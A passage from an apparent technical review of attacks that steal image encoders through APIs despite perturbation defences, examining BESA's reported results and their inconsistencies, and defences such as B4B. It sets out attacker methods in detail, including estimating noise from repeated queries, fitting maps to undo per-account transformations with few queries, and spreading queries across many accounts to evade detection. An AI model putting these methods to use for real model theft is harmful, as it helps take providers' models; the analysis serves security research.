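$$\frac{a_{\text{rec}} - a_{\text{pert}}}{a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{pert}}}$$

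Ren and colleagues don't report $a_{\text{clean}}$, the attack's accuracy without a defence, so we can't calculate from their paper what share of the lost accuracy BESA recovers. On CIFAR-10 under noise, BESA raised StolenEncoder's accuracy from 62.33% to 78.59%. That gain is 92% of the loss if $a_{\text{clean}}$ is 80%, but 59% if it is 90%.

Results from other encoders give a rough idea of how well StolenEncoder works on unperturbed vectors. Liu and colleagues used it to copy an encoder Google trained on ImageNet, OpenAI's CLIP image encoder and Clarifai's commercial encoder. The copies scored 97% to 99% on MNIST and 68% to 79% on SVHN. With BESA, StolenEncoder reached 97% to 98% on MNIST and 69% to 70% on SVHN under single defences, so recovery may have been nearly complete on MNIST.

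The two sets of results are not directly comparable on Fashion-MNIST. The three copies scored 85% to 90%, and even the target encoders scored no more than 91.49%, whereas StolenEncoder with BESA scored 94% to 98%. Those higher scores are possible, because a target trained on clothing pictures should do better at clothing than a general-purpose encoder.

Target accuracy under each defence is also missing. For top-k, Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 encoder allows a guess at what customers would have lost:

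| Entries kept | Target accuracy | Surrogate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 80.67% | 79.43% |
| 100 | 78.07% | 78.66% |
| 50 | 72.57% | 74.48% |
| 30 | 68.24% | 69.49% |
| 10 | 56.59% | 61.39% |

In BESA's CIFAR-10 test, top-k lowered StolenEncoder's accuracy by at least 12.57 points, by the same reasoning as for rounding. In this table, a loss of that size falls between 30 and 10 retained entries, where customers lost 12 to 24 points. The comparison is loose because Liu and colleagues' downstream task was traffic signs, but it suggests that BESA was undoing a perturbation too damaging for most providers to apply to every customer.

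Ren and colleagues also leave out the value of k, the number of decimals and the size of the clean entries, so the strength of all three defences is uncertain. They didn't test crafted poisoning, so none of the results applies to it.

Gaps like these are common in research on model stealing. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers evaluate model-stealing attacks on image classifiers. They found 47 papers and concluded that only a small fraction of the attacks could be compared with one another, partly because many papers report too few measures. They considered work on encoders and other models too scattered for general conclusions.

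One of the measures Oliynyk and colleagues discuss would be especially useful here. Fidelity is the share of test inputs on which the copy and the original give the same answer, right or wrong. For encoders, let $y_t(x)$ be the label a downstream classifier gives image $x$ using the target encoder's clean vector, and $y_s(x)$ the label it gives using the surrogate's. Over $N$ test images,

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[y_s(x_i) = y_t(x_i)\big]$$

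where $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If BESA really brings back the target's clean vectors, the surrogate should start to repeat the target's particular mistakes, and fidelity should rise along with accuracy. If the recovery network merely makes training easier, accuracy could rise with a smaller increase in fidelity. Ren and colleagues report only accuracy.

### Errors in the reported figures

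BESA's headline improvement of up to 24.63% is in percentage points and comes from plain matching on MNIST, where accuracy rose from 71.24% to 95.87%. Ren and colleagues discuss this figure under single defences, but that test combined rounding and noise. The largest gain against a single defence was 23.56 points, also for plain matching on MNIST, with rounding. The mistake hardly changes the size of the claim, but the headline figure is for the weakest attack on the easiest images.

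The paper also gives 16.26 points as the largest gain on "more complex datasets", with ImageNette and SVHN as examples, but that gain was on CIFAR-10. BESA added at most 11.13 points on SVHN, and no more than 7.74 points to either plain matching or StolenEncoder on ImageNette.

Another error concerns plain matching on MNIST under noise and top-k combined. The text reports that BESA raised accuracy from 70.99% to 92.29%, but the table has 95.03%. StolenEncoder scored 92.29% under the same defences, so someone probably copied the figure from the wrong row.

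A more serious problem appears when the main results are set beside a second experiment in the same paper, which tests BESA on defences it hasn't trained for. Both experiments include runs without BESA. What the attacker trained the recovery network on can't affect these runs, so their results should agree. For StolenEncoder, they often don't:

| Dataset and defence | Main experiment | Second experiment |
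|---|---|---|
| MNIST, top-k | 87.39% | 62.35% |
| MNIST, rounding | 85.46% | 68.14% |
| MNIST, noise | 83.59% | 78.28% |
| Fashion-MNIST, top-k | 85.49% | 59.96% |
| Fashion-MNIST, rounding | 84.25% | 66.52% |
| Fashion-MNIST, noise | 83.98% | 74.83% |
| CIFAR-10, top-k | 63.55% | 61.82% |
| CIFAR-10, rounding | 64.57% | 59.33% |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 62.33% | 60.66% |

The largest gap in this table, 25.53 points, is bigger than BESA's headline gain. Ren and colleagues may have used stronger perturbations or different training settings in the second experiment, but they don't mention doing so. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap if these results are also averages of ten runs. The accuracy of an attack without recovery depends on something the paper doesn't report, and every gain in the main table is measured from that accuracy.

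This is a good reason not to rely on the exact gains. The finding that BESA helps is more credible, because there was a gain in every small-image comparison, usually far larger than a copying error could explain.

### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

No one appears to have independently replicated BESA. The paper was published in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in 2025 and had nine Scopus citations by March 2026. Its entry in the research database of Ren and colleagues' university has no link to code.

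In the closest later work, *I Can Still Steal Your Encoder* (2026), Xiao, Dong and colleagues report stealing encoders with little loss of quality despite B4B, the defence that perturbs vectors more heavily for suspected thieves. Their result supports the general idea that attackers can get past perturbation, but it comes from a different attack on a different defence, so it doesn't verify BESA's figures.

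A replication would need only public image collections and a few days of computing, and two extra runs would make it much more informative than the original. Training the surrogate on clean vectors would provide the missing upper limit on accuracy. Training it on clean vectors passed through the recovery network would show how much of the gain comes from removing the perturbation.

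## What must the attacker know, and what happens when a guess is wrong?

The attacker trains BESA's networks on encoders they built themselves, called shadow encoders, then uses the networks on a target they can't inspect. The repair works on the target only if the attacker has guessed several things correctly. They must have simulated the provider's defence at roughly the right strength, and their shadow encoders must produce vectors that resemble the target's in length, scale and internal structure. The perturbation must also depend only on the clean vector, because the recovery network receives only the returned vector.

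### A defence the attacker didn't simulate

Ren and colleagues assume that the provider's defence is on the attacker's list, but they also test what happens when it isn't. They trained BESA on two of the three basic defences and attacked encoders that used the remaining one. Surrogate accuracy rose in all 45 combinations of dataset, attack and defence, by 3.15 to 17.57 points. These are the average gains on the four small-image collections, next to those from the main experiment:

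| Defence | Gain when BESA trained on it | Gain when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 11.6 | 8.0 |
| Rounding | 11.6 | 7.7 |
| Noise | 11.4 | 9.0 |

At face value, an attacker who guesses wrong keeps between two thirds and four fifths of the benefit. Ren and colleagues suggest that new defences share patterns with known ones. This is plausible for top-k and rounding, which can both turn small entries into zeros. It is less plausible for noise, which doesn't do this but shows the largest gain.

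That gain is also hard to reconcile with BESA's own procedure, which repairs a vector only if a detector flags it. In this test, the detectors were trained to recognise top-k and rounding, and a noisy vector has neither extra zeros nor short decimals. They should have classified it as clean, so BESA should have left it unchanged and produced no gain. Either the detectors flagged noisy vectors by mistake or the experiment skipped detection. The paper doesn't report which recovery networks BESA chose.

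The baseline accuracies for these gains also often disagree with the main experiment. On MNIST under top-k, plain matching without recovery scored 79.65% in the main experiment but 57.43% in this one, though the two cases appear to be the same. BESA raised the lower figure to 64.47%, which Ren and colleagues call significantly higher, but that is still about 15 points below the main experiment's result without recovery.

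In other cases, BESA did better against a defence it had never seen. For plain matching on SVHN under top-k, surrogate accuracy was 68.24% when BESA had trained on top-k and 76.59% when it hadn't. On CIFAR-10 under rounding, the figures were 71.34% and 77.34%. Training only on other defences shouldn't make a network better at undoing the one it faces, so something else must differ between the two experiments.

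The results probably also contain copying errors. Under unseen noise, StolenEncoder's accuracy on both SVHN and ImageNette is 59.87% without BESA and 66.17% with it. Cont-Steal with BESA also has the same accuracy on both, 68.33%. The results are too inconsistent to show how much a wrong guess lowers a stolen encoder's accuracy.

Evidence from classifiers suggests that a wrong guess about the defence can make the attacker's copy much less accurate. In *Neural Honeytrace*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested D-DAE against their own method, which alters a classifier's answers to leave a hidden mark in any copy. D-DAE's recovery network had apparently been trained on other defences. On CIFAR-10, a copy trained on the answers as returned reached 83.23% accuracy, while one trained on the "recovered" answers reached only 61.08%. With a different way of choosing queries, recovery lowered accuracy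 from 77.23% to 60.90%. But a wrong guess isn't always harmful, since D-DAE barely changed the copy's accuracy against four older marking methods.

*Augmenting Model Extraction Attacks Against Disruption-Based Defenses*, the journal version of D-DAE, reports the only tests on real services, Microsoft Azure and Face++. These tests also involve classifiers. They matter because the attacker couldn't choose the defence. But an outsider can't see a commercial service's clean outputs, or even confirm that the service perturbs them on purpose. A more accurate copied model would therefore show that the attacker's extra processing helped, but not that it undid a defence.

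### The right defence at the wrong strength

Ren and colleagues list the unknown amount of noise among the difficulties BESA must overcome. They vary the surrogate's architecture and the recovery loss in their experiments, but report no test in which the attacker simulated the wrong amount of noise.

For top-k and rounding, the attacker can read the strength off the returned vectors by counting the nonzero entries or the decimals. For noise, they can send one image several times and see how much the answers vary. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, give the standard estimate. For $n$ answers $v_1, \dots, v_n$ with average $\bar v$ and $D$ entries each, the noise variance is about

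$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{D(n-1)}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\lVert v_j-\bar v\rVert^2$$

The typical relative error of this estimate is $\sqrt{2/(D(n-1))}$, which is about 1.7% for ten answers with 768 entries each and about 6% for two answers with 512 entries each. Even two answers give a close estimate because every entry has its own sample of the noise.

This method fails if the provider always adds the same noise to the same image, which Xu and colleagues suggest as an extension to ADAGE. Repeated queries would then return identical vectors, so the attacker could not estimate the noise's strength by comparing them.

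The single-entry model from earlier shows what a wrong estimate costs. Suppose the clean variance is $s^2$, the real noise variance is $\sigma^2$, and the attacker trained for a noise variance of $\tau^2$. The network multiplies each returned entry by $a = s^2/(s^2+\tau^2)$, and its mean squared error is

$$a^2\sigma^2 + (1-a)^2 s^2$$

The first part is the noise that remains, and the second is the damage from shrinking the clean value. With $s^2 = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.2$, the results are:

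| Noise variance the attacker trained for | Factor $a$ | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no recovery) | 1 | 0.200 |
| 0.05 | 0.952 | 0.184 |
| 0.2 (correct) | 0.833 | 0.167 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.300 |

An attacker who underestimates the noise loses some of the benefit of recovery, but one who overestimates it by a factor of more than 2.5 would do better without recovery. Shrinking every entry equally doesn't affect a surrogate trained with a cosine loss, but a recovery network that uses relationships between entries can also get the vector's direction wrong. Training the recovery network on a range of noise strengths is an obvious precaution.

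### Do different encoders arrange their features alike?

The attacker can measure the length and scale of the target's vectors from the API's responses. The target's internal structure is harder to guess and matters more. As shown earlier, a network can remove nearly all the noise if it has learned the subspace that contains the clean vectors, but the attacker learns that subspace from other encoders.

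Contrastive training gives different encoders little reason to share one. Take a trained encoder and rotate all its output vectors with the same rotation matrix $Q$. Cosine similarities depend on lengths and dot products, and neither changes:

$$(Qc_1)\cdot(Qc_2) = c_1\cdot c_2$$

A loss based on cosine similarity is therefore the same for both versions, and which one training reaches depends on chance. Fewer rotations are possible for encoders that never output negative numbers, because most would produce negative entries, but the entries can still be reordered.

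To see how much this matters, suppose the clean vectors have 512 entries with a variance of 1 and lie in a 32-dimensional subspace. The attacker projects the returned vectors onto a 32-dimensional subspace from an unrelated encoder. On average, this wrong subspace contains only 32/512 of the clean vector's squared length. The mean squared error per entry is then about

$$\Big(1-\frac{32}{512}\Big) + \frac{32}{512}\times 0.2 = 0.95$$

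Projecting onto the right subspace would have given an error of 0.0125, and leaving the vectors alone would have given 0.2. Projecting onto the wrong subspace lowers cosine similarity to the clean vector from 0.91 to about 0.23.

A network trained on 128 different encoders wouldn't make exactly this mistake. If it treats them all alike, it learns something close to shrinking every entry by the same factor. A large network could instead memorise the 128 subspaces, recognise which one a noisy vector came from, and project onto it. It would then do very well on new images from the shadow encoders but fail on the target. The attacker can only catch this by testing recovery on encoders left out of training. Ren and colleagues tested their detectors that way, but they report no such test for the recovery networks.

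The best evidence on shared structure comes from text encoders. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang et al., 2025) compared the vectors that different encoders give to the same text. For encoders built on different base networks, the average cosine similarity was between −0.03 and 0.04, no higher than for random vectors. For three encoders all built on BERT, it was between 0.38 and 0.68. A text's vector from one of these three was almost always closer to the same text's vector from another than to any other text's vector.

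Jha and colleagues then trained a network, vec2vec, to translate vectors from one encoder's space into another's, using a separate set of vectors from each encoder with no text represented in both. The training aims to make translated vectors hard to tell from real ones, return a vector to where it started when it is translated there and back, and preserve the similarities between pairs of vectors.

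Among the text-only encoders, the translated vector was closer to the correct vector than to any of the other 8,191 candidates in 82% to 100% of cases. Removing the part that preserves similarities between pairs reduced accuracy for one pair of encoders from 91% to zero.

So different encoders do share structure, but mostly in how vectors relate to each other, not in what each entry means. BESA's recovery network receives one vector at a time, so it can't use those relationships. This also limits what it can learn from the shadow encoders.

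The same experiments show that cosine similarity alone can be a misleading measure of recovery. For one pair of encoders, vec2vec reached a similarity of 0.87 and found the right text 95% of the time, while a simpler matching method reached 0.85 and almost never found it. If an encoder's vectors all point in roughly the same direction, a recovered vector can have a high similarity to the original while containing little information about its own input.

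It is uncertain how far these results extend to image encoders. Translation from CLIP, which was trained on images as well as text, found the right match in 0% to 72% of cases, depending on the other encoder. Translation also needs many vectors. The share of correct matches was 1% with 10,000 vectors from one of the encoders, 81% with 50,000 and 92% with a million. Liu and colleagues copied Clarifai's encoder with 5,000 queries, which would be far too few for translation.

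### What carries over anyway

The regularities that encoders share, such as how quickly the entries fall off from largest to smallest, stay the same however the entries are shuffled. They help an attacker to repair top-k only partly. If every order of the entries is equally likely, the attacker can't tell the deleted entries apart, so the best guess is the same number for all of them. For an encoder with no negative outputs, filling every gap with a typical value corrects the overall bias towards zero. The attacker still doesn't learn which deleted entries were large, which is the information that distinguishes one image from another.

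An attacker is much better off knowing which public network the target encoder was adapted from. Many companies build encoders this way, and Jha and colleagues' results for BERT suggest that encoders adapted from the same network produce feature vectors whose entries still partly match. An attacker who guesses the original network could adapt it many times to make the shadow encoders. BESA's varied pool of shadow encoders is sensible if the original network is unknown, but otherwise wasteful.

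An encoder thief also has something that vec2vec does without: both encoders' answers to the same images. Let $E(x_i)$ be a shadow encoder's vector for image $x_i$, and $v_i$ the target's noisy answer. The attacker can look for the matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert W E(x_i) - v_i\rVert^2$$

and use it to translate the shadow encoder's vectors into the target's coordinates. Zero-centred noise largely cancels in this fit. By the estimate used earlier, 5,000 answers with a noise variance of 0.2 and 512 weights per output entry leave an error of about 0.02 from noise, on top of any real differences that a matrix can't bridge. The attacker could then perturb the translated vectors and train a recovery network that knows the target's own arrangement.

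But $W E(x)$ already predicts the target's clean vector for any image $x$, so it is itself a surrogate encoder. The better the attacker can align a shadow encoder with the target, the less they gain from recovery.

### Learning from the target's own noisy vectors

For Gaussian noise, the attacker may not need shadow encoders at all. Wang, Cui and colleagues trained a network to remove noise from text vectors when the attacker only ever sees noisy ones, with a single noisy answer per text. They used Stein's unbiased risk estimate (SURE), a formula from statistics that estimates the error of a recovery network $G$ without any clean vectors:

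$$\lVert G(v)-v\rVert^2 + 2\sigma^2\sum_{j=1}^{D}\frac{\partial G_j(v)}{\partial v_j} - D\sigma^2$$

The first term measures how far the network moves the returned vector, so on its own it would be smallest for a network that changes nothing. The sum in the second term measures how strongly each output entry follows the same input entry, which penalises a network for copying the noise. On average over the noise, the whole expression equals the true squared error, so the network that minimises one also minimises the other.

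This is easy to check on a single entry, when the network simply multiplies by $a$. The average of SURE is

$$(1-a)^2(s^2+\sigma^2) + 2a\sigma^2 - \sigma^2$$

With $s^2 = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.2$, it is smallest at $a = 0.833$, where it equals 0.167. These match the ideal factor and error in the table above, although the calculation used no clean values.

The sum of derivatives is slow to compute exactly for long vectors, so Wang, Cui and colleagues estimate it by making small changes to the input in random directions. Their network outputs a correction to the returned vector rather than a whole new vector, so it starts from a sensible guess.

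The attack aimed to reconstruct the original text, not to copy the encoder. Against noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, it improved BLEU, a standard score for matching word sequences, by about 154% over an existing attack trained on the same noisy vectors. Scores for overlapping words rose by 32% to 60%. Some of this gain came from training the noise remover and the text generator together, so the figures don't measure noise removal alone. They still show that an attacker can learn useful structure from a target that never returns a clean vector.

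An encoder thief has the same access and could use the same formula, which would avoid the mismatch between shadow and target encoders. But the formula requires Gaussian noise of known strength and doesn't apply to rounding or top-k. A thief who makes few queries would also have few vectors to learn from.

### What poor shadow data cost on classifiers

Tang and colleagues ran the clearest test of whether shadow data has to resemble the target. They tested classifiers and gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence and its strength, so wrong guesses about either can't explain the results.

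The comparison covered three attacks. D-DAE trains on shadow classifiers. The partial Bayes attack, described earlier, averages matching outputs from a collection built around the target's true outputs. D-DAE+ trains D-DAE's network on that same collection. D-DAE and D-DAE+ differ only in their training data, so the gap between their results measures how much imperfect shadow data weakens the attack.

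Recovery worked well against MAD, the defence that misdirects the attacker's training. In the 256-category Caltech256 test described earlier, D-DAE raised the copy's accuracy from 66.20% to 80.16%. D-DAE+ reached 81.62% and partial Bayes 82.80%, almost as high as with no defence. The shadow classifiers were nearly as useful here as the target's own outputs.

The results on CUB200, photographs of 200 bird species, were much less even. A copy of the undefended classifier reached 71.28%.

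| Defence | No recovery | D-DAE | D-DAE+ | Partial Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse Sigmoid | 57.71% | 61.41% | 68.93% | 71.35% |
| MAD | 49.90% | 60.94% | 69.16% | 71.16% |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 52.09% | 39.09% | 53.43% | 71.61% |
| Rounding to one decimal | 63.27% | 46.10% | 63.91% | 66.33% |
| ModelGuard-W | 32.14% | 23.11% | 58.97% | 67.69% |

Against rounding, D-DAE lowered the attacker's score by 17 points, while D-DAE+ barely changed it. Both attacks use the same network design, so the design can't explain the drop. Against ModelGuard-W, which picks the change that should most mislead an attacker who doesn't attempt recovery, better training data raised the score by 36 points.

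Tang and colleagues tested D-DAE against these five defences on four datasets, and it lowered accuracy in 10 of the 20 combinations. It raised accuracy on every dataset against Reverse Sigmoid and MAD, but lowered it on every dataset against ModelGuard-W. D-DAE+ lowered accuracy in only three combinations.

This is probably because the shadow classifiers learned from the attacker's query images and their original labels. For CUB200, these were general photographs from ImageNet, so the shadow classifiers weren't classifying birds. Their answers may have been more or less confident than the target's, or spread differently across the categories. The recovery network then learned to produce answers typical of the wrong classifier. Rounded answers were already fairly accurate, so recovery could worsen them more than it could improve them.

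Both attacks in the last two columns need the target's true answers, so their results show how much better knowledge would help, not what an outsider could achieve. On CUB200, the random variations of those answers would typically change a true class probability of 0.5 by only about 0.0125, though Tang and colleagues describe the variations as fairly loose. The attacker doesn't know which answer belongs to which image, but the collection contains close copies of every answer they want to recover. The partial Bayes attack is therefore best read as a rough upper bound on recovery.

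Even this knowledge wasn't always enough. In another attack, the thief started with 1,000 images and used the partly trained copy to design further queries. On Caltech256, the copy reached 63.16% with no defence and 8.48% against MAD. D-DAE raised the 8.48% to 17.89%, and partial Bayes raised it to 36.26%. A poor copy probably produces poor queries, so recovering the answers more accurately undoes only part of the defence's effect.

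### Perturbations that depend on more than the vector

BESA's recovery network receives only the perturbed vector, without the image. That input is enough for top-k, rounding and ordinary noise, which treat a vector the same way whichever image it came from. In crafted poisoning, the provider pushes each vector away from what a stand-in encoder returns for the same image. Two images with identical clean vectors could therefore get different perturbations, and the network wouldn't have enough information to determine their directions.

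Adaptive Misinformation is a similar case among classifiers. When an image looks unlike the provider's training data, the defence mixes in the answer of a second network trained to be wrong. Using D-DAE against this defence lowered the copy's accuracy on three of four datasets. But D-DAE helped every time against MAD, whose changes also depend on the image. Dependence on the image is therefore an obstacle, but not always a serious one. An attacker could also give the recovery network the image as a second input, as BESA does for its detectors.

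A perturbation can also depend on earlier queries, which may even help the attacker. Tang and colleagues tested a defence that replaces each answer with the nearest entry in a list that grows over time. When they sent the same 50,000 images twice to the Caltech256 classifier, 2,335 answers changed because the list had since gained closer entries. For those images, averaging the two answers cut the mean distance to the clean answer from 0.300 to 0.193. ModelGuard-S avoids this leak by keeping its answers consistent.

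### Can the attacker detect a wrong guess?

The attacker can check a repair by applying the simulated defence to the recovered vector and comparing the result with the returned one. In the earlier six-number example, the network turned (0.82, −0.47, 0, 0, −0.91, 0) into (0.80, −0.46, 0.08, 0.07, −0.90, 0.12). Applying top-k again gives (0.80, −0.46, 0, 0, −0.90, 0), which nearly matches the returned vector. A large mismatch would reveal a bad repair, but a match is weak evidence of a good one, because any values with magnitude below 0.46 in the three zeroed positions would have given the same result.

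For Gaussian noise, SURE is a stronger check. The attacker can use it to estimate a recovery network's error on the target's own vectors, even if they trained it on shadow encoders. If the estimate is higher than the noise variance times the number of entries, the network is making the vectors worse.

The most dependable way to test a guess is to train one surrogate on the returned vectors and another on the recovered vectors, then compare them on a small set of labelled images. Both can use the same stored answers, so for attacks like StolenEncoder the comparison needs no extra queries. The losses in Tang and colleagues' tests apply to an attacker who uses the recovered vectors without checking them. An attacker who checks can discard those vectors if the guess was wrong, and wastes only computing time.

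## Does recovery work against per-user defences and watermarks?

Ren and colleagues tested BESA only on perturbations that treat every user alike. A provider can also perturb each account's vectors differently, or hide a watermark in them to prove theft later. No published experiment has tested a recovery network like BESA's against either defence, but researchers have attacked both in other ways.

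### How B4B singles out thieves

The best-known per-user defence is B4B, from *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*. It relies on how much of the feature space each user's queries cover. A customer who classifies traffic signs gets vectors from one small part of the space, while a thief who wants the whole encoder needs vectors from all over it.

To measure this, the provider divides the space into 4,096 regions, called buckets, using locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to put nearby vectors in the same bucket. Dubiński and colleagues use random projections. In the usual version, the provider draws 12 random directions and records whether a vector points along or against each one. The 12 results identify one of $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ buckets. An account's coverage $E$ is the share of buckets that contain at least one of its vectors.

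After 50,000 queries, images of clothing, house numbers or CIFAR-10 objects had filled less than 30% of the buckets. Varied ImageNet photographs filled 80% of them after about 100,000 queries.

The provider then adds Gaussian noise whose standard deviation depends on coverage:

$$\sigma = \lambda\left[\left(\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)^{E/\beta} - 1\right]$$

Here $\beta$ is the coverage that the provider considers excessive, $\alpha$ is roughly the noise at that point, and a tiny $\lambda$ keeps the noise low until then. With the paper's main settings ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.8$, $\lambda = 10^{-6}$), the formula gives:

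| Buckets filled | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.0002 |
| 50% | 0.006 |
| 70% | 0.18 |
| 80% | 1.0 |

Finally, the provider applies a secret transformation, drawn at random for each account, to the noisy vector. On the six-number vector from earlier, with invented settings and no noise, three of the options look like this:

| Transformation | Vector |
|---|---|
| None | (0.82, −0.47, 0.13, 0.04, −0.91, 0.26) |
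| Affine: scale and shift each entry | (2.64, 0.97, −1.61, 0.02, −0.61, 0.48) |
| Shuffle | (0.26, −0.91, 0.82, 0.04, −0.47, 0.13) |
| Pad with constants | (0.82, −0.47, 0.13, 0.04, −0.91, 0.26, 0.5, −0.4) |

A fourth option turns the vector into a binary string. The provider can also combine transformations. Most of them kept customers' accuracy on CIFAR-10 within a quarter of a percentage point of the original 90.41%. The binary version lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and by 7 points on house numbers.

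### What B4B did to customers and thieves

Dubiński and colleagues protected an encoder pre-trained on ImageNet and gave each account its own affine transformation. The thief sent ImageNet photographs from a single account:

| User | CIFAR-10 | STL10 | House numbers | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, no defence | 90.41% | 95.08% | 75.47% | 91.22% |
| Customer, B4B | 90.24% | 95.05% | 74.96% | 91.70% |
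| Thief, 50,000 queries, no defence | 65.20% | 64.90% | 63.10% | 88.50% |
| Thief, 50,000 queries, B4B | 35.72% | 31.54% | 19.74% | 70.01% |
| Thief, 100,000 queries, no defence | 68.10% | 63.10% | 61.50% | 89.00% |
| Thief, 100,000 queries, B4B | 12.01% | 13.94% | 19.96% | 69.63% |

This is a much better tradeoff than adding equal noise for everyone, which harmed customers and thieves alike. B4B lowered these customers' scores by at most half a point, but they all had narrow tasks. A company running a search engine for all kinds of photographs would also fill many buckets, and B4B would treat it as a thief.

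Under B4B, the thief's copy got worse on CIFAR-10 and STL10 when the thief sent another 50,000 queries. A thief could respond by stopping early, because B4B adds almost no noise to the first answers. Liu and colleagues copied Clarifai's encoder with 5,000 queries, but the B4B experiments didn't test a single-account thief who sent fewer than 50,000.

The thief could also repeat each query and average the returned vectors. If the provider draws fresh noise each time, averaging would reduce it. The noise level depends on how many buckets an account has filled, and repeating an image doesn't fill any new ones. Dubiński and colleagues don't test this either.

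It is also unclear how much of the damage came from noise. At 50,000 queries, coverage was still below 80%, so the formula gives a standard deviation below 1. Yet the thief's CIFAR-10 accuracy (35.72%) was almost the same as under equal noise with a standard deviation of 10 (36.32%).

The transformation may have contributed, because adding the same large constants to every vector makes them all point in a similar direction, and the thief trained with a contrastive loss, which usually compares directions. Subtracting the average vector before training would fix that. The paper reports no thief who faced the transformation without noise, so its results can't separate the effect of the transformation from that of the noise.

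### Can a recovery network undo a secret transformation?

If an attacker applied thousands of random transformations to shadow encoders' vectors and trained a recovery network to reverse them, the network would learn only what those transformations have in common. It would not learn the specific transformation that the provider randomly chose for the attacker's account.

Shuffling is an example of the problem. If every order is equally likely, any of the six numbers in the example could belong in any position. The guess that minimises expected squared error is then their average, −0.02, in all six places. This recovered vector contains almost no information about the image, so the attacker would do better to use the shuffled vector unchanged.

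Some transformations are easy to undo without a network. Padding adds entries that never change, so the attacker can find and delete them. Scaling and shifting change each entry's average and spread, which the attacker can measure over thousands of answers and use to standardise the entries. Shuffling cannot be reversed this way, but it makes BESA's task little harder because separately trained encoders already arrange their entries differently.

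A thief with one account may not need to reverse the transformation at all. Suppose the API returns $v = Ac + t$, where $c$ is the clean vector, $A$ is a secret invertible matrix and $t$ a secret shift. A linear classifier that scores clean vectors by $w \cdot c + b$ has an exact equivalent for the transformed ones:

$$w\cdot c + b = w'\cdot v + b', \qquad w' = (A^{-1})^{\top} w, \quad b' = b - w'\cdot t$$

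For this reason, B4B's affine transformation does almost no harm to customers or to the thief. The thief's surrogate learns to produce transformed vectors, and anyone who uses it trains a classifier on those vectors.

In *WET*, Shetty, Xu and Lau (2024) multiplied every vector returned by a text encoder by a secret matrix, then trained a surrogate model on the results, as a thief would. When they applied the inverse matrix to the surrogate's output, the resulting vectors closely matched the provider's originals, which is direct evidence that the surrogate had learned the transformation.

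Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured how much WET changes vectors in *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service*. The watermarked vectors' cosine similarity to the originals was between −0.015 and 0.01, no higher than for unrelated vectors. Yet they gave 93.27% accuracy at classifying the sentiment of film reviews, compared with 93.54% for clean vectors. So for invertible transformations, a returned vector's similarity to the clean one is a poor guide to how useful it is to a thief.

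### Thieves with several accounts

The secret transformations are there to stop a thief from spreading queries over several accounts, each with low coverage and little noise. Vectors from different accounts don't fit together until the thief has mapped them into a common space. For two accounts with affine transformations and no noise, the map is

$$v_1 = A_1A_2^{-1}(v_2 - t_2) + t_1$$

The thief doesn't know these matrices or shifts, but can send the same images through both accounts and fit a linear model to the pairs of returned vectors. Dubiński and colleagues tested such models on 10,000 further images. The binary transformation was the hardest to map, and errors remained even when the model was fitted on 10,000 shared images.

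They then ran complete thefts with affine transformations and 100,000 queries in total. In the two-account attack, the thief used the first 10,000 queries from each account to learn the map.

| Accounts | Queries per account | CIFAR-10 | STL10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 12.01% | 13.94% |
| 2 | 50,000 | 39.56% | 38.50% |
| 3 | 33,300 | 33.87% | 38.57% |
| 4 | 25,000 | 33.98% | 34.52% |
| 5 | 20,000 | 32.65% | 32.45% |
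| 6 | 16,700 | 26.62% | 26.85% |

Splitting the 100,000 queries between two accounts worked much better than sending them all from one. But on CIFAR-10 the result was only about four points better than stopping after 50,000 queries with a single account, and adding more accounts mostly made it worse. Dubiński and colleagues conclude that theft is impractical because remapping uses up more data as accounts are added. They write that with ten accounts, remapping would leave no usable data.

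That conclusion depends on spending 10,000 queries per account on the map. This encoder returns 2,048 numbers, so without noise, 2,049 suitably varied images are enough to determine any affine map exactly. If the provider only scales and shifts each entry, as in the paper's diagrams, two images with different values in an entry are enough to work out how to convert that entry. Noise makes this harder, but a new account's first answers contain almost none. A more careful thief could probably map accounts that use affine transformations with far fewer queries, but the binary transformation would remain an obstacle because it discards information.

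Xiao and colleagues claim to have beaten B4B altogether. They presented their attack at PRCV, a Chinese computer vision conference, in October 2025 and published it in January 2026. According to the abstract, the attack gets around the coverage estimate, the noise and the transformations, and the stolen encoder performs almost as well as the original. The abstract contains no accuracy figures and doesn't describe the method, so it is unclear whether the attack uses a recovery network.

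The claim is strong, because even without a defence, the thief in the B4B experiments reached only 65% to 68% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 90% for customers. Making a copy almost as good as the original would require a better basic attack and a way past B4B, unless Xiao and colleagues used different encoders or measured success differently.

Other defences that judge each account separately offer no protection when an attacker splits queries across accounts. *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) tested PRADA, a detector that looks for unusual patterns in a client's queries, on a classifier of handwritten digits. Against one client sending 2,500 queries, PRADA had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms) of 63.2%. When the attacker spread the queries over 400 clients, the score fell to zero, because each client sent only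 six or seven queries and PRADA needs 50 before it runs its test.

Pooling all clients' queries raised the score to 90.8%, but this improvement did not hold when the attacker hid the attack in harmless traffic that made up 99% of the total. PRADA then caught 99.3% of the malicious queries, but only about 1% of its alarms were correct, the same share as if it had flagged every query.

B4B protects better against an attacker who uses many accounts. Sending 250 queries from each of 400 accounts would yield almost noiseless vectors, but in 400 different coordinate systems. 250 queries per account are too few to fit a general affine map, though they could be enough to fit simple scaling and shifting.

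### Watermarks in returned vectors

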